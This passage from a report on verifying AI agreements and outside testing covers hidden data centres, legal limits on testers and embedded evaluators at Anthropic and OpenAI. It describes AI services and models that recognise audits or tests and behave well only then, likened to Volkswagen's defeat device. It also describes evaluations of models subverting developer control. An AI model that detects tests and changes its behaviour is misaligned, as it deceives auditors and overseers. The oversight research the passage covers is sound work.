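The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also had to deal with both declared and undeclared activity. For decades it mainly accounted for the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme while its declared material passed inspection. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

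Intelligence agencies and informants have often found secret nuclear sites before inspectors did. The United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, and IAEA inspectors visited it the following month. Syria's suspected reactor shows why such visits matter. Israel bombed the building in 2007, and the published pictures were not enough to establish what it had been. IAEA inspectors found particles of undeclared processed uranium at the site in 2008, and the agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

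Enriching uranium leaves particles that can survive a clean-up, but a chip that trained a forbidden model is physically the same as one that predicted the weather. An inspector who arrives after the training has finished may find only hardware and whatever records the operator chose to keep. An AI agreement would therefore depend more than a nuclear one on continuous monitoring, and less on visits after a suspicion arises.

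Nuclear accounting also has a fairly stable threshold. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, and it designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. The computing needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls as algorithms improve, so a number of unaccounted-for chips that was harmless when states signed an agreement might later be enough to matter.

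The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a more encouraging comparison. Wasil and colleagues note that they included promises to exchange data and not to interfere with the other side's satellites. These commitments made outside observation more reliable without requiring entry to any building. States could make similar promises about AI, such as leaving cooling equipment visible, and breaking such a promise would itself be a warning sign.

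### How detection depends on size

The chance of finding an undeclared site depends heavily on how much computing it holds. The table below uses the same training run of 10^25 operations. It assumes about 1.55 kilowatts of facility power for each H100, the ratio implied by Patel's estimate for 100,000 chips at Memphis:

| H100s | Facility power | Time for the training run | Prospects for satellite images alone |
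|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 10 months | Almost none, since the equipment would fit in an ordinary building |
| 5,000 | 8 MW | 2 months | Poor |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 1 month | Poor without a tip about where to look |
| 100,000 | 155 MW | 3 days | Good for finding a large industrial site, fair for recognising it as a data centre |

The last column is a judgement, because nobody has published a measured detection rate for sites that a state was trying to hide. Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing, even though it draws on announcements and news reports, which a government hiding a data centre would avoid.

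Finding a building is also only the first step. Suppose analysts screen 10,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are undeclared data centres. If their method flags 80 percent of the data centres and 2 percent of everything else, it will produce:

Data centres flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4

Other buildings flagged: 9,995 × 0.02 = about 200

Only one flag in 51 would be correct. This would still greatly help an inspector, who would have 204 places to visit instead of 10,000, but it would be far too little evidence for a public accusation.

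The second step is to show that a building holds AI chips. Pictures of cooling equipment help, but other kinds of computing need cooling too. Purchase records, a delivery traced to the address or testimony from someone who has been inside would be much stronger evidence. Evidence that chips exist does not always identify the buildings that hold them. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 chips into China, an estimate based on court cases and reporting on smuggling, not on pictures of the buildings where the chips ended up. At 1.55 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 700 megawatts, which would be conspicuous in one place but less so if they were spread over 90 buildings, each holding 5,000 chips and drawing about 8 megawatts.

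Showing what the chips compute is the hardest step. Even if outsiders obtained electricity readings that suggested a site was training a model, the readings would not show which model it was or whether an agreement allowed the training. Without access to the site, outsiders would probably need intelligence or an insider to find out.

Larger projects also involve more potential informants. If each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 18 percent for 20 people and 87 percent for 200:

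1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

In practice, each person's chance of blowing the whistle would not be independent of the others', because a government would choose people it trusted and might punish all of them for one person's disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore lists the number and loyalty of the people involved as the main uncertainty about whistleblowers.

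## What limits outside observers: law, access and tests that are recognised

A government can keep inspectors away from a secret data centre. A company that sells its product to the public has less control over who examines it, but the company may be able to detect a test and make the product behave well until it ends, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

### Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit in ordinary driving. The engineers attached portable gas analysers to the exhausts of a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove the cars on motorways, hills and city streets in California, and took the Passat about 4,000 kilometres to Seattle and back.

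The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on a hilly route. But both Volkswagens met the limit when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory.

Hills and hard acceleration raise emissions, so the road results could have had an innocent explanation. The BMW's results made that less likely, because it was driven in similar conditions. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about half a million cars, but California's regulator retested some and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The engineers had found the discrepancy with a modest research grant, but it took a regulator with power over sales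 to get Volkswagen to explain it.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise a laboratory test. It switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Passing the laboratory test was no evidence that these cars were clean, because cars rigged to cheat the test passed as often as cars that were not. Formal work on audits finds the same for AI services that can distinguish an auditor's requests from a customer's.

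A provider can mislead an auditor even if it recognises only some of the auditor's requests. Suppose it gives every customer a cheaper model than the one it advertises, but recognises 90 percent of an auditor's 200 requests and answers those with the advertised model. Only 20 replies come from the cheaper model, so the auditor would estimate a substitution rate of 10 percent when the rate for customers is 100 percent.

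An AI model may also recognise a test without being programmed to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls this "evaluation awareness". Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The other two are that some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo was seeking access inside AI companies when it made this argument, but the Volkswagen case supports its point about evaluation awareness.

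Europe responded to the scandal by adding a road test with portable analysers, which has applied to new car models since September 2017. AI testers can do something similar by sending varied, realistic requests from ordinary accounts, or by using volunteer panels. These methods give testers less control, so differences in settings can cause false alarms.

### When a test breaks the rules

Testers may need to collect data automatically, use false identities and try to get round safeguards, all of which many AI services and social networks forbid. The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". For years, researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime under the act.

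The legal risk to researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has fallen. In 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination using fake job-seekers would not violate the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* that the Act does not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone counting a chatbot's biased answers, and it does not stop a company from suing.

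A company can also sue for breach of contract. In 2022 an appeals court found that the data firm hiQ probably did not violate the Act by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the firm accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Researchers face less legal risk if they collect public pages without logging in. In 2024 a court ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit another company, Bright Data, from doing this. But testing a chatbot usually requires an account, and therefore agreement to the terms.

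### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for showing them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. On 3 August 2021 it closed their accounts, which also cut them off from its official research tools.

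Facebook said the extension collected data about people who had not agreed to it, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose ads were public. Two days after Facebook closed the researchers' accounts, an FTC official wrote that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research, which undermined its legal excuse. Browser extensions can be a privacy risk, but the concern is weak when the data are the names of political advertisers.

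Researchers now depend even more on the data Facebook chooses to provide. In August 2024 its owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to track popular posts. Its replacement, the Content Library, is open to academics and non-profit researchers who apply. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

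### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published reports saying that hate speech had flourished on X under Elon Musk. X sued CCDH in July 2023, alleging that it had collected posts in breach of X's terms and had used someone else's login to a commercial service for analysing them. X sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

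Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false, yet it wanted compensation for the harm they did. X appealed, and that autumn it changed its terms to demand $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day beyond its limit.

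The ruling does not establish a general right to collect posts, and a group without money for lawyers might have given up long before it was issued. After the ruling, CCDH also came under pressure from the American government. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on its British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four other Europeans, accusing them of promoting censorship. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily barred the authorities from detaining him.

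### Rights to data and protection for testers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can obtain public data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or public health. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for non-public data through a national regulator. To qualify, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

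On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that forbade them to collect it themselves. The other two concerned X's advertising archive and its blue verification ticks. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

The Act allows some research that X's terms would forbid, but it does not suit many of the tests in earlier sections. It does not cover a small reseller that swaps models, and a journalist or hobbyist may not qualify as a researcher. It also gives researchers a right to access data, but not permission to try to break a chatbot's safeguards.

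In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a "safe harbour" for such tests. AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. They would also protect testers' accounts from suspension, with an independent reviewer to handle access or appeals. Account protection matters because a company can end a test much faster by closing an account than by going to court.

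Later that year the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI testers from a law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that most of the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account bans, which the exemption would not remove. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research. The promise binds only the companies that adopt it, and those with the most to hide can choose not to.

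### Suppliers and funders

A company can quickly cut off outside testers by banning their accounts. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films and publishing examples. It then banned two more accounts opened to finish the work. Testers can spread requests over several accounts and save every reply as it arrives, though using extra accounts may break the terms of service.

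Satellite observers depend on companies that need government licences and whose largest customers are often governments. In October 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's pictures of Afghanistan. In March 2025 the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to pictures supplied through an American government programme, after Washington ordered a halt. Neither case involved a data centre, but the Defense Department has called xAI's Southaven site critical to national security and could ask sellers to withhold pictures of it on those grounds.

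Observers can buy satellite images from sellers in different countries, hire an aeroplane or use free European satellite images. The free images are too coarse for counting cooling fans, so most estimates of data centre capacity would be impossible without commercial ones.

Money can also affect what observers study or publish. Cloudflare sells protection against the crawlers it exposed, and SemiAnalysis sells its construction data. Epoch AI, the source of many of the satellite estimates, built a mathematics test called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and kept back some problems to check for cheating.

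A measurement can be correct even when the observer has a conflict of interest. The best way to address the conflict is to publish enough detail for a rival to repeat the measurement, as Epoch AI does with its cooling formulas. Disclosing who paid is useful, but it doesn't tell readers how much the payment affected the result.

Evaluators who work with AI companies' confidential information cannot publish everything, so their independence matters more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never ties payment to results. But an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in its *Updates* in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It still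 relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models, which the companies could withdraw.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what outsiders miss. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and has let METR read fuller versions.

In May METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on whether AI could automate research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

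For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than even a careful outsider would conclude from the public report.

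The third case concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was literally consistent with that number, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of it.

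METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published a broader study of the speed-up the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

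Outsiders can check part of the estimate because it draws on an index of benchmark scores, and anyone can run benchmarks on released models. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Testing that guess would require internal data, such as how Anthropic's staff use AI and how much computing power they have.

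METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Because, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

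In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from a simple extrapolation that AI might be less than a year from fully driving its own improvement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to support such a precise date, and outside observers cannot check whether the missing evidence would narrow it.

The sensitivity of the material affected what was published more than a formal right to publish did. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text of the October review but removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for the November study, and much more of its evidence was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the removed information was not important to its conclusions except where noted.

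### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like" access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six staff have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

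OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The five arrangements differ in scope and in who controls publication:

| Assessor | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with access to internal tools | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some removals |
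| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | METR publishes; OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can ask for removals, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
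| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The OpenAI arrangements are narrower. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused.

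Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce's own description supports this argument. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, which is a fair reading because the main audience for that work is OpenAI's researchers.

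Under an unusual restriction, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees say in interviews unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks but also gives the company influence over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

These terms still improve on those OpenAI described in November 2025, when its contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. Assessors can now explain how removals affect their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see findings that the public cannot.

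The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says some safety information could help malicious users, and details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the November removals were meant to avoid speeding up other AI developers. If Anthropic has found methods that double the pace of progress, publishing them could speed up the whole industry. But the removals also protect its lead over competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

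A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the removals make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to Parliament in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason is a much weaker argument against this request, because a committee that kept the report secret would not be helping other developers.
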